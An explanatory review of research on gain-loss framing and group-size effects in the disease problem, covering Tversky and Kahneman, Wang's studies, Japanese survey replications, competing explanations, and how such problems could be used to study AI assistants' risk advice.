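# How AI advice on life-and-death risks depends on the size and description of the affected group

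## A certain rescue, a gamble and the number of people at risk

Public-health officials, doctors and rescue teams sometimes have to choose between an action with a known result and one that could turn out much better or much worse. Psychologists study such choices with short written problems in which a respondent either saves some people for certain or takes a chance on saving everyone. The answers depend on the odds, on how the problem describes the outcomes and, in some experiments, on how many people are at risk. People now also ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about risk, and researchers can use the same problems to study the assistants' advice.

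### The disease problem

Most of this research goes back to an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave 152 students a classroom questionnaire about an unusual disease that threatened to kill 600 people in the United States. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the students chose A and 28 percent chose B.

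Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Programmes C and D are A and B reworded, since 200 of the 600 people live if 400 die. But 22 percent chose C and 78 percent chose D, so the share choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower than with the first wording. Describing the same outcomes by what is saved or by what is lost is called gain-loss framing. The framing gap is the percentage of sure choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

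The problem's numbers give both options the same expected outcome, which is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The gamble saves 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure option. The averages therefore give no reason to prefer either programme, and the choice shows only a person's attitude to risk. Someone who takes the sure option is risk-averse, and someone who takes the gamble is risk-seeking. (*Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) uses the terms a little more widely. There, it is also risk-averse to take a sure $800 over an 85 percent chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average.) Neither attitude is a mistake. The political scientist Brian Gaines (2025) writes in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* that "Risk aversion is a taste, not an error." But that does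 not explain why the taste reverses when the same options are described by how many people will "die" instead of how many will be "saved".

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, which holds that each wording suggests a different reference point. Readers of the "saved" version take 600 deaths as given and see each life saved as a gain, while readers of the "die" version start from no deaths and see each death as a loss. Each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before it. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option, and 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. The theory also holds that people underweight moderate probabilities when the alternative is certain, which strengthens both preferences.

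The reversal matters to theorists because it violates invariance, the principle that different descriptions of the same choice problem should yield the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), rank invariance among the hardest principles of rational choice to give up. If people agree that two versions are equivalent when they see them together, they should answer them alike when they see them apart. Respondents fail this test even when they answer both versions within a few minutes. When shown the conflict, they are typically puzzled, and after rereading they still want the certain rescue in one version and the gamble in the other, while also wanting to be consistent.

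Kahneman and Tversky saw two ways to guarantee consistent answers. One is to translate every problem into a single standard form before deciding. The other is to decide by expected numbers alone, which they thought had some appeal for human lives but was clearly inadequate for money. They did not call everyone who switches irrational. Acting on the description as given saves effort, and in the disease problem it is not obvious which preference a person should drop.

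The versions may not be equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a reader could take 200 as a minimum. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this kind of ambiguity produced most or all of the effect. Joe and Leif (2013), in *"Exactly"*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, reran the problem with more precise wording and still found the effect. The objection is still a useful warning to anyone who writes new versions, since readers could interpret a vague phrase differently at 6 people than at 6,000.

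Later studies mostly find an effect in the same direction, but a smaller one. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the report of the "Many Labs" project, tested 13 psychological effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants, and 10 of the effects replicated consistently. The disease problem was one of these, but Gaines notes that its estimated effect was only 53 to 67 percent as large as the original. In autumn 2020, he asked 1,000 Americans a version about relaxing pandemic restrictions and found a gap of about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. He had also changed the wording, and his gain version happened to make it easier to see that the options had equal averages. Most other replications from that year found effects at least as large as the Many Labs estimate, though none matched the 1981 figure. More recently, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found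 the usual shift towards the gamble under loss wording among 2,058 US adults, who answered on a six-point scale. A gap of 50 points is therefore a poor benchmark for comparing AI systems with people, because the typical human gap is smaller and varies with the wording and the sample.

### Changing the number at risk and nothing else

Gain-loss framing changes the words and keeps the 600 people. The opposite experiment keeps the words and changes the number. Multiplying every count of people in the problem by the same factor does this cleanly:

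| People at risk (N) | Sure option | Gamble | Expected number saved, either option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 live, 4 die | one-in-three chance that all 6 live, otherwise none | 2 |
| 600 | 200 live, 400 die | one-in-three chance that all 600 live, otherwise none | 200 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 live, 4,000 die | one-in-three chance that all 6,000 live, otherwise none | 2,000 |

In every row, the sure option saves a third of the group, the gamble succeeds one time in three, and the two options have the same expected outcome. Only the group size, N, differs between rows, so any change in the share of people (or of AI answers) favouring the sure option is a group-size effect.

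A test of how the number of people at risk affects choices must keep the probabilities fixed, because if both changed, their effects could not be separated. Scaling the probabilities alone can reverse a preference. In an epidemic question reported by Tversky and Kahneman, most respondents preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When both probabilities were divided by ten, most preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100.

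Whether it is a fault to choose differently when the group size changes depends on the reason for the shift. The shift doesn't violate invariance, which applies only when the form of a problem changes and its outcomes stay the same. Four deaths and 4,000 deaths are different outcomes, so a person who answers the first row differently from the third has not contradicted herself, as someone who picks A and then D has. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved is indifferent between the options in every row, so she could also pick the sure option in one row and the gamble in another without inconsistency.

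A little algebra shows what could produce one. Let *v*(*x*) be the value a person attaches to saving *x* people, with *v*(0) = 0, and let *w* be the weight that person gives to a one-in-three chance. The sure option wins when

*v*(N/3) > *w* × *v*(N).

Suppose that value grows as a power of the number saved, *v*(*x*) = *x*^*a*, with *a* below 1. Functions of this shape fit many human judgements of loudness and brightness. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) applies the same idea to lives under the name psychophysical numbing, which means that each further life is given less weight as the number at risk grows. With *a* = 0.5, saving four times as many people counts only twice as much. When this function is substituted into the inequality, N^*a* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving (1/3)^*a* > *w*. A person with this kind of numbing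 therefore makes the same choice for 6 people as for 6,000.

So numbing alone does not imply a group-size effect. For the effect to appear, the curve has to bend differently at different sizes, or the person has to use a different rule for small groups. The logarithmic curve *v*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*) bends unevenly in this way. On it, saving 2 people out of 6 is worth about 56 percent as much as saving all 6, while saving 2,000 out of 6,000 is worth about 87 percent as much as saving all 6,000, so the sure option becomes more appealing as the group grows. Experiments that vary N can show which pattern people actually follow.

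### Two other changes that look similar

Many well-known findings about numbers and compassion come from experiments that changed something else along with the size of the group. In one common design, the number saved stays fixed while the population at risk grows. Bartels and Burnett (2011) describe a study in which participants judged a programme that would save two pedestrians a year. One group read that these were 2 of the 4 people killed annually at an intersection, and another that they were 2 of the 1,700 killed annually in car-related accidents in Pennsylvania. The first group judged the programme more favourably. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked about clean water that would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000, and respondents tended to favour helping the smaller camp.

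These studies measure how much a rescue seems to be worth when no gamble is offered as an alternative. The proportion saved also changes with the size of the camp, since 4,500 people are 41 percent of the smaller camp and under 2 percent of the larger. The same design would be badly flawed if applied to the disease problem. Suppose the sure option still saved 200 people when the number at risk rose from 600 to 6,000, while the gamble kept its one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The gamble would then save 2,000 people on average, and that higher average would be enough to explain a shift towards it.

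The other change is from a described individual to a group known only by statistics. People tend to give more help to the described individual, which is called the identifiable victim effect. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic illustration in 1968. Many people will send small donations for a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an expensive operation, but almost no one will donate in response to a report that worse hospital funding will cause a few more preventable deaths. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) adds the case of Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations.

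Jenni and Loewenstein point out that the two cases differ in several ways. The public knows the child's face and story. Her death is certain without help, while statistical deaths are only probable. The decision to help her comes after the accident rather than before it, which brings in blame and responsibility. She is also the only person at risk, so rescuing her saves the whole group. When they varied these features separately, they found strong support only for the last. Small and Loewenstein, in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, call it somewhat surprising that the effect is "just" a matter of proportions, since Schelling's intuition was that identified people stir emotion in a way statistics do not. Either way, a comparison between "a girl named Anna" and "600 residents" cannot isolate the effect of N, because it also changes the description and usually the proportion saved.

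### Language models as advisers

AI assistants are built on language models, which are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to calculate how probable each possible next word or word fragment is in a passage. A model produces an answer by picking a fragment, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Developers train the model further to respond helpfully to questions. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, unlike conversational models, which answer directly.

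Because the program usually picks fragments partly at random, the same question can produce a recommendation for the sure option on one run and for the gamble on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Toubia and colleagues kept it at zero in most of their simulations and tried 0.7 in one. A single answer is therefore weak evidence. The share of sure choices over many runs is a better measure, much as Tversky and Kahneman reported the share of students who chose each option. The labels and order of multiple-choice options can also influence models' answers, according to earlier work cited by Toubia and colleagues.

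The type of answer requested matters as much. "Which programme should I adopt?" calls for a recommendation. The user still decides, and the model can lay out both options, ask what the user cares about or decline to pick. "You are in charge; choose A or B" calls for the model to choose, and its choice takes effect directly if it is running a system on someone's behalf. A model may well answer the two differently, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Predicting what a person would choose is a third task, which Toubia and colleagues gave to models when they built "digital twins" of their survey respondents. The twins reproduced the human framing effect. This is evidence about how well a model imitates people, but only weak evidence about the advice it would give when it isn't imitating someone.

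When a person's risk preferences shift with the size of the group, the shift affects that person's own decisions. If millions of people consult the same model, a similar shift in its advice would push many separate decisions in the same direction, and any resulting errors would not average out.

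## How people's choices change with the size of the group

Most of the evidence on group size comes from the psychologist X. T. Wang, who varied the number of patients in the disease problem but kept the one-in-three odds. Wang and Johnston (1995), in *Perceived Social-Context and Risk Preference*, compared groups of 6, 60, 600 and 6,000 patients, and also asked about patients from the participant's own family. Wang (1996), in *Framing Effects*, repeated the comparison within a larger experiment on 902 undergraduates in introductory psychology courses. Each student answered one of 26 problems, assigned at random. Of these students, 316 got a problem about a fatal disease, and the rest chose between ways of rescuing paintings or money. The disease problems scaled the two original options to each group size and described the stated outcomes as "exact scientific estimates".

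Shimizu and Udagawa (2011), in *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people's attitude to risk*, set these results beside those of a third study, which Wang published with Simons and Brédart in 2001. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the gamble:

| People at risk (N) | 1995, gain | 1995, loss | 1996, gain | 1996, loss | 2001, gain | 2001, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
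| 6 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 60 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 66.7 | – | – |
| 600 | 40.0 | 68.0 | 41.9 | 76.5 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 40.9 | 61.4 | 38.7 | 66.3 | – | – |
| 6 billion | – | – | – | – | 36.0 | 66.0 |

With the options worded as gains, between 58 and 70 percent of people gambled when 6 or 60 lives were at stake, and about 40 percent did when the number was 600 or more. Most of the drop came between 60 and 600, with similar choices at 6 and 60 and at 600 and 6,000.

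Shimizu and Udagawa conclude from this work that people gamble more when the group at risk is small under both wordings, and that the increase is larger under gain wording, which often makes the framing gap disappear for groups of 6 or 60. But in Wang's early data, the group-size effect is almost entirely among people who read about lives saved. In the 1995 and 1996 samples combined, 64 percent gambled for the two smaller groups under gain wording and 40 percent for the two larger ones. Under loss wording, the figures were 69 and 68 percent.

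The same totals give a framing gap of about 27 points for the larger groups and 5 points for the smaller ones, a difference that chance is unlikely to produce. The individual comparisons are much less reliable, because each wording at each size had only 30 to 50 participants, few enough that a gap can easily be off by 20 points in either direction. An "absent" gap at N = 6 may therefore be one that the study was too small to detect. Wang also reports the gap at 6,000 as significant at the 5 percent level, but its test statistic of 3.73 falls just short of the 3.84 threshold.

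### Relatives, strangers and extraterrestrials

Wang suspected that a group of six makes people think of a family, and tested this by describing the patients as close relatives. In the 1996 experiment, 67 percent gambled for six relatives under gain wording, the same share as for six anonymous people. Under loss wording, 90 percent gambled for the relatives and 76 percent for the anonymous people, but with just over 30 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The 1995 study found similar results for family members, with 72 percent gambling under gain wording and 94 percent under loss wording.

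These family results include a framing gap of more than 20 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap vanishes in small groups. Wang responds by dividing framing effects into two types. In a bidirectional effect, the majority takes the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, as in the original disease problem. In a unidirectional effect, the majority makes the same choice under both wordings, and only its size changes. Wang regards the bidirectional kind as the irrational one, since a person with a clear preference keeps it. That seems too generous to the unidirectional kind, because a respondent who would take the sure option for her relatives under one wording and the gamble under the other has violated invariance, whatever most other people choose.

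Wang, Simons and Brédart varied the number of relatives more finely. People chose the gamble more often as the number of relatives in the endangered group rose. They found a framing gap only in groups that mixed relatives with strangers. They took this to mean that wording matters when people are undecided, as they might be if having a relative in the group makes them favour the gamble and having a stranger in it makes them less willing to gamble. The lack of a gap in all-relative groups conflicts with the earlier family results, which shows how much results from these small samples can vary.

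In their next experiment, the researchers raised the number at risk to 6 billion, roughly the Earth's population at the time. They found a gap of 30 points when the group was human and no gap when it was extraterrestrial. Both groups are huge and anonymous, so size alone doesn't determine whether wording has an effect. The researchers concluded that the effect occurs only in unfamiliar kinds of decisions and also depends on how good an outcome the person is aiming for. In a last experiment, they balanced the wording of the options and found that even the direction of the framing effect depended on people's initial preference for risk in that situation.

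### Two tests on the Japanese public

Almost all of Wang's participants were university students. Shimizu and Udagawa wanted to know whether other people would respond the same way, and put the problem into a national opinion survey that interviewers conducted face to face in November 2005. The 1,397 respondents had an average age of 54, and only 17 of them were students. The problem was one of 70 questions and came in groups of 6, 60 and 600 (there was no room on the questionnaire for 6,000). A second test followed on the web in February 2010, with an average age of 42, six group sizes and 1,893 usable answers. These are the percentages who chose the gamble:

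| People at risk (N) | Interviews, gain | Interviews, loss | Web, gain | Web, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43.4 | 54.0 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 60 | 32.6 | 58.4 | 34.3 | 47.5 |
| 150 | – | – | 33.1 | 48.4 |
| 600 | 31.2 | 45.5 | 29.6 | 46.8 |
| 6,000 | – | – | 24.8 | 43.1 |
| 60,000 | – | – | 26.1 | 43.0 |

Gambling again rose as the group got smaller, and this time it rose under both wordings. Shimizu and Udagawa estimated the size of the effect with a logistic regression, a standard model for choices between two options. Under gain wording, each tenfold increase in N lowered the odds of gambling by about 23 percent in the interviews and 18 percent on the web, with no detectable difference under loss wording. (The article gives the p-value for the interviews as .002 in one place and .020 in another. The estimate and its standard error fit .020, which still counts as significant.)

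The framing gap did not disappear. The main evidence is the web result, a gap of 20 points at N = 6, the largest of the six gaps. The interviews are less clear, because the gap at N = 6 was 11 points with a p-value of .059. Shimizu and Udagawa count that gap as present, but by the usual 5 percent rule it would have counted as absent in Wang's table.

The Japanese respondents were also more cautious throughout, usually by 10 to 30 points. Under gain wording, most of them still took the sure option for six people, whereas most of Wang's students gambled. So although people gamble more often for a small group than for a large one, whether a majority does so depends on who is asked.

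In the interviews, 431 of the 1,397 respondents said they didn't know or gave no answer, and the analysis leaves them out. They made up about 30 percent of respondents at every group size, so excluding them probably didn't cause the group-size effect. It does make the percentages less representative of the public.

### Does experience with a group matter?

Shimizu and Udagawa suggested that students and the public may differ because wording loses its influence when the group in the problem resembles one that the person knows well. Six is about the size of a family and sixty is not far from the size of the groups students meet at school, whereas older adults also belong to companies, unions and clubs of many sizes. Shimizu and Udagawa tested this idea in *How Can Group Experience Influence the Cue Priority?* (2011) using the same 1,893 web respondents, so the study is a further analysis of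 the second test, not an independent replication.

They first picked out 723 heads of household and homemakers who lived with children. At N = 6, the framing gap in this subgroup was 10 points and not significant, compared with 26 points among everyone else. They then picked out 670 people who were strongly committed to organisations with 10 to 199 members. At N = 60, the gap in this subgroup was also 10 points and not significant, compared with 14 points among everyone else.

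The data don't support Shimizu and Udagawa's conclusion that the framing effect is absent for group sizes people have lived with. Splitting a sample leaves fewer people in each comparison, which makes a non-significant result more likely even when the effect is real. The parents' gap between gain and loss wording was also non-significant at 60, 150 and 600. Among the 290 people who belonged to both subgroups, the gap was non-significant at every size, even at 600, where 37 percent gambled under gain wording and 63 percent under loss wording. With only 46 people in that comparison, a non-significant gap of 26 points doesn't show that framing had no effect.

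A fairer test is whether the gap is smaller in the subgroup than among everyone else. The article reports that it is, with p-values of .007 for the parents and .028 for the organisation members. But comparing the published percentages directly gives a p-value of about .2 for the parents and well above .5 for the organisation members. A difference between 10 and 14 points can't be significant with 50 to 120 people in each cell. The idea about experience could still be right, and the parents' result is in the predicted direction, but the idea needs a study designed to test it.

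### Explanations

Wang's explanation is evolutionary. For most of human history people lived in small bands, and losing two-thirds of a band could have been nearly as bad as losing all of it. A small group might therefore make people feel that "we all live or die together", as Wang puts it, and only the gamble offers a chance of saving everyone. This fits the identical figures for six strangers and six relatives under the gain wording, and the effect of adding relatives to the group. Bloomfield, Sager and colleagues (2006) found that participants gambled more when they cared more about the victims or saw them as more dependent on one another. Their study found a framing effect only for a group of the participant's friends who did not know each other, and it was the reverse of the usual one.

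Other results suggest that kinship explains at most part of the group-size effect. *Social-Organizational Knowledge and Managerial Decision-Making* describes a test in which executives took more risks when more of the endangered people were close to them. Students did not, although most of the evidence for the group-size effect comes from students. Group size also affects choices when the groups are not human. In Wang's own painting problems, 38 percent of participants gambled under gain wording when there were 6 paintings, and 18 percent when there were 6,000. Under loss wording, the shares were 61 and 39 percent. In a 2006 experiment by Bloomfield, participants gambled more for small groups than for large ones, both with humans and with animals.

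An old explanation for choices about money is that people gamble more readily when they are "playing for peanuts", because losing a small sum doesn't hurt. Under gain wording, 48 percent of Wang's students gambled over $6, but only 8 percent did over $6,000. Shimizu and Udagawa doubt that the same motive applies to lives, since people don't see four deaths as a trivial loss. They also note that small sums typically make people less cautious without leading most of them to gamble, whereas most of Wang's students gambled when the group was small. This second argument is weaker for Shimizu and Udagawa's own respondents, most of whom chose the sure option under gain wording.

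**A curved value scale.** The logarithmic curve from the previous section predicts that, under gain wording, people gamble more when the group is small, with the biggest change between 6 and 60. The Japanese web results look roughly like that. Under loss wording, the curve predicts more gambling when the group is large, because the sure loss looks relatively worse. On this curve, 4 deaths out of 6 are about 83 percent as bad as 6 deaths, while 4,000 deaths out of 6,000 are about 95 percent as bad as 6,000. But the Japanese respondents gambled less in the larger group. A curve of this kind could explain a gap between the two wordings that grows with N, but not gambling that falls with N under both.

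Wang later proposed the ambiguity-ambivalence hypothesis to explain why the effect of wording disappears in small groups. According to this hypothesis, people first look for cues that mattered in human evolution, such as kinship or a small group, and wording influences them only if these cues are missing or conflict. Wording would therefore affect choices about 6,000 people, where there is no strong cue, but not choices about six, where the small size of the group is itself a strong cue.

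This hypothesis explains the results for mixed groups of relatives and strangers well. It has more difficulty with the family results of 1995 and 1996, where the wording still moved choices by more than 20 points even though the cue was about as strong as it could be. It also has difficulty with the Japanese respondents, whose choices depended on the wording at every group size. Shimizu and Udagawa say that the Japanese public ranks the cues differently from American students. But unless someone measures that ranking separately, the hypothesis can fit almost any result.

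Wang also proposed that people have a minimum acceptable number of survivors in mind. If that minimum is no more than a third of the group, the sure option always meets it. If it is higher, the sure option always falls short and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of meeting it, so a person who cares most about reaching the minimum will gamble. The wording can shift the choice by making an outcome look closer to the minimum or further from it. Group size would then affect choices if people demand a larger share of survivors from small groups. Someone might accept 2,000 survivors out of 6,000 but find 2 out of 6 intolerable.

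The best evidence for this comes from another of Wang's experiments, in which the sure option saved two-thirds of the group and the gamble saved only one-third on average. A substantial proportion of participants still gambled when the group was small or a family. In a group of six, that means giving up four certain survivors for an average of two. A strong wish to save everyone can explain this choice, but psychophysical numbing can't, because it would make the four certain survivors look even better by comparison.

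The account also fits the differences between lives and property. Overall, 35 percent of the students took the sure option for lives, 62 percent for paintings and 65 percent for money, and Wang had predicted that people would gamble more when lives were at stake. The account's weakness is that Wang inferred the minimum from the choices instead of asking participants for it. A simple check would be to ask them, at each group size, how many people would have to survive for them to accept the sure option.

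The Japanese public may be less comfortable with numbers than university students. Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, found that people's ratings of the separate options accounted for almost all of the choices of highly numerate people, but that wording had a large additional effect on less numerate people. Other work links lower scores on cognitive tests to a preference for sure options. Together these would explain why the Japanese respondents were more cautious and still showed a framing gap at N = 6. But Shimizu and Udagawa did not measure numeracy, and they call the explanation premature. A difference between students and the public also can't explain the main effect, which is that both groups gamble more for six people than for six thousand.

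David Mandel's objection that readers may take the 200 survivors to mean "at least 200" could also apply to group size. On that reading, the sure option saves more people on average than the gamble. If readers of the loss version also take the 400 deaths as a minimum, the sure option is worse on average than the gamble. The two versions then describe different outcomes to readers, so it is sensible for their choices to differ between them.

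Suppose people read large round numbers as "at least" that many but take small ones literally, so that 2 means exactly 2. The framing gap would then shrink in small groups, much as it did for Wang. Without the possible extra survivors in the gain version and extra deaths in the loss version, people should gamble more under gain wording and less under loss wording. But Wang's students gambled about as often under loss wording at every size, and the Japanese respondents gambled more for six people than for 6,000. So the "at least" reading might contribute to the vanishing gap, but it can't be the main cause of the group-size effect. Stating both numbers ("exactly 2 people will live and exactly 4 will die") would remove the ambiguity. Wang's phrase "exact scientific estimates" doesn't quite do this, because an exact estimate can still be an estimate of a minimum.

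### How firm the effect is

The result for the gain wording is the most dependable, because it held in all four tests, across two countries and three methods of asking. Reducing the group from 600 people to 6 raised the share of respondents who chose the gamble by 24 percentage points in 1995 and 25 in 1996, and by 12 and 14 points in the two Japanese tests. The Japanese figures are probably the better guide for people in general, since they come from larger and more varied samples.

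Under loss wording, the same change raised gambling by 2 points in 1995, lowered it by 1 in 1996, and raised it by 9 and 17 points in Japan. Group size probably has an effect there too, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. The gap seems to vanish mainly among students. Shimizu and Udagawa cite two further student replications of this result, by Bloomfield in 2006 and by Zhang and Miao in 2008, but they twice failed to replicate it with the public.

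In the studies with published percentages, each participant answered a problem about only one group size. People asked about a group of 6 chose differently, on average, from people asked about 6,000, but the studies don't show how many individuals would change their answer if they saw both versions, or whether they would want to stand by the change. The Many Labs project, which tested the framing gap most thoroughly, used only the 600-person problem, so the group-size effect hasn't had a comparable test.

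## When a larger or smaller group is a good reason for different advice

People gamble more readily for 6 lives than for 6,000, but it doesn't follow that an adviser should. On the strictest view, an adviser should save as many people as possible on average, and advice should never change with the size of the group. The two options save the same number on average, whatever the group's size, so any change in the advice must come from something other than the lives at stake.

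But when the options tie, neither answer is wrong, so an adviser who counts only expected lives can switch between them without lowering the expected number of lives saved. The standard theory of rational choice also allows this switching. As Tversky and Kahneman describe it, a rational person prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the values the person attaches to the possible outcomes. This rule doesn't require 6,000 lives to have exactly a thousand times the utility of six.

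The strict view also assumes that the two questions differ only in the size of the group. In practice, a larger group often differs in other ways, and some of those differences are good reasons for different advice.

### One draw or many

In the disease problem, a single draw decides whether everyone lives or dies, so the chance that nobody survives the gamble is two in three, whether N is 6 or 6,000. Many real treatments succeed or fail separately for each patient. If each patient has an independent one-in-three chance of surviving, the average number of survivors is still N/3, but the chance that nobody survives is (2/3)^N. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of survivors typically falls from the average, is √(N × 1/3 × 2/3).

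| People at risk (N) | Average survivors | Standard deviation, separate draws | Chance that none survive, separate draws | Chance that none survive, one shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.2 | 8.8% | 66.7% |
| 60 | 20 | 3.7 | about 3 in 100 billion | 66.7% |
| 600 | 200 | 11.5 | practically zero | 66.7% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 36.5 | practically zero | 66.7% |

If each patient's outcome is drawn separately, a gamble with 600 patients saves between about 177 and 223 people 95 percent of the time, so it hardly differs from saving 200 for certain. With six patients, the gamble is still risky, because fewer than two survive about 35 percent of the time.

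Group size can justify different advice. Suppose the sure option saves a third of the patients, while the treatment gives each patient a 35 percent chance of survival. Among six patients, the sure option saves two. The treatment has a 35 percent chance of saving more than two and a 32 percent chance of saving fewer, so a cautious adviser could reasonably turn it down. Among 6,000 patients, the treatment has a more than 99 percent chance of saving more than the 2,000 saved by the sure option, so even a very cautious adviser should recommend it. This reasoning favours taking more risk with large groups, but people in the experiments took more risks for small ones.

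Most real risks fall somewhere between the two cases. A new vaccine may fail for everyone if it doesn't match the virus, while its side effects occur independently from person to person. Even a weak correlation between patients' outcomes makes the number of survivors in a large group much harder to predict. If the correlation between any two patients' outcomes is 0.1, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they are always the same, the standard deviation for 6,000 patients is about 900 survivors, compared with 37 if the outcomes are independent.

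A question to an adviser often doesn't specify whether the patients share a single draw or each have a separate one. "The treatment has a one-in-three chance of saving the patients" could mean either. The sure option can be vague too. If "The treatment saves a third of patients" describes an average over separate draws, about 2,000 out of 6,000 patients will survive, but exactly two out of six will survive only 33 percent of the time. An AI model might assume a shared draw at one group size and separate draws at another, and an answer of "A" or "B" wouldn't reveal this.

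The number in the question can also depend on who is asking. Suppose a health ministry asks about 6,000 patients, and 1,000 clinics each ask about their own six. A widely used AI assistant could be advising all of them at once. If one draw decides the outcome everywhere, the clinics together face the same gamble as the ministry, so telling every clinic to gamble and the ministry to take the sure option is contradictory advice. If each clinic has its own draw, the advice is no longer contradictory. Each clinic still faces all or nothing, but across the country about 2,000 people survive, with a standard deviation of about 89.

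### One patient or many

Psychologists have studied whether people treat a group of patients like a repeated bet. The comparison goes back to 1963, when the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a single bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but would accept 100 such bets. The series wins $5,000 on average and loses money less than one time in 1,000. Samuelson thought the colleague's two answers were inconsistent, though others have defended them.

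In 1990, Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky asked physicians and students about either one patient or a group of comparable patients, and the answers often differed. In a scenario about a blood condition, students recommended the risky treatment more often for an individual woman than for many women. If treating many patients is like placing many bets, the opposite should happen, and doctors should be more willing to recommend a risky treatment with a good average result when they consider a group.

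Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000), in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*, retested this scenario with 1,013 prospective jurors. They varied the number of patients, the wording of the possible answers, and whether the risk appeared as a probability or as a frequency. The last change matters because people naturally speak of a "30 percent chance" for one patient and "30 out of 100" for a group, so a difference that seems to come from group size could come from how the risk is described. None of the three changes significantly affected how strongly people recommended the treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw the revised answer wording recommended treatment more often for the group, the reverse of the 1990 result. Dekay and colleagues concluded that the reported differences between decisions for individuals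 and for groups "are not robust."

Other studies also found little difference. In Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994), for example, physicians were about as willing to prescribe a drug to one patient as to recommend it in a guideline. But Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) asked about repeated treatments for one patient's chronic knee pain, and people accepted the risk more readily when they considered the whole series, as they did with repeated bets.

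A likely explanation is that people will add up gains and losses for one person but not across several people. Someone who wins five bets of $200 and loses five of $100 is $500 richer. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the net gain is 40 years, but the patients who lost two years get nothing from the others' gains. Dekay and Kim (2005) found that people considered it less appropriate to combine medical outcomes across patients than to combine one person's winnings and losses.

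Whether this reluctance is correct is a moral question. An adviser who adds up benefits across patients has a reason to accept more risk as the group grows, if each patient's risk is separate. For one who refuses to add them up, the size of the group makes no difference, because the adviser can decide what is best for a typical patient and recommend it to everyone. Neither principle supports the 1990 pattern, in which a treatment good enough for one woman became less attractive for many women in the same position.

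Better information about each person could justify different advice for a smaller group. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, point out that clinical guidelines rely on a limited list of patient characteristics, while a clinician usually knows more about the patient. If both the guideline's writers and the clinician use their information perfectly, leaving the choice to the clinician gives better results, but if clinicians make enough mistakes, the guideline may do better. An AI assistant with the medical histories of six patients can therefore reasonably depart from the rule it would recommend for 6,000 strangers. This doesn't justify a group-size effect in the disease problem, which gives no such details for a group of any size.

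The adviser's role may also influence the advice. Infection Control Today reports on a study in which people who imagined themselves as a doctor or medical director tended to choose more active treatment, even when it carried risks. The researchers suggest that action is easier to justify from those positions, but an option that is easier to justify to others isn't necessarily better for the patients. A medical director is also responsible for more patients than a doctor, so comparing the roles can't isolate the effect of group size.

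### Extra caution about catastrophes

People who favour the sure option for a large group are most likely to say that losing everyone would be a catastrophe. The best argument for this is that 2,000 survivors from a town of 6,000 could care for orphans, keep the hospital open and preserve the town's knowledge and values, none of which would be possible if everyone died. An adviser who includes these effects no longer faces a tie, because the sure option has the better expected outcome. The adviser can therefore recommend it by ordinary averaging, without a special rule about catastrophes.

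Apart from those effects, the case for extra caution is much weaker. Unless someone has already decided who will live, each person has a one-in-three chance of survival under either option, so nobody at risk has a selfish reason to prefer one of them. When the options aren't tied, caution can also mean fewer survivors. An adviser who accepts 1,500 certain survivors out of 6,000 to avoid the gamble saves 500 fewer people on average.

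Extra caution also doesn't always favour the sure option more as N grows. Suppose an adviser adds a large fixed penalty to any event that kills more than 1,000 people. At N = 600, neither option can kill that many, so the two are tied. At N = 1,200, the rule favours the sure option because it causes only 800 deaths, while the gamble has a two-in-three chance of causing more than 1,000. At N = 6,000, the rule favours the gamble because the sure option causes 4,000 deaths and always incurs the penalty, while the gamble has a one-in-three chance of avoiding it.

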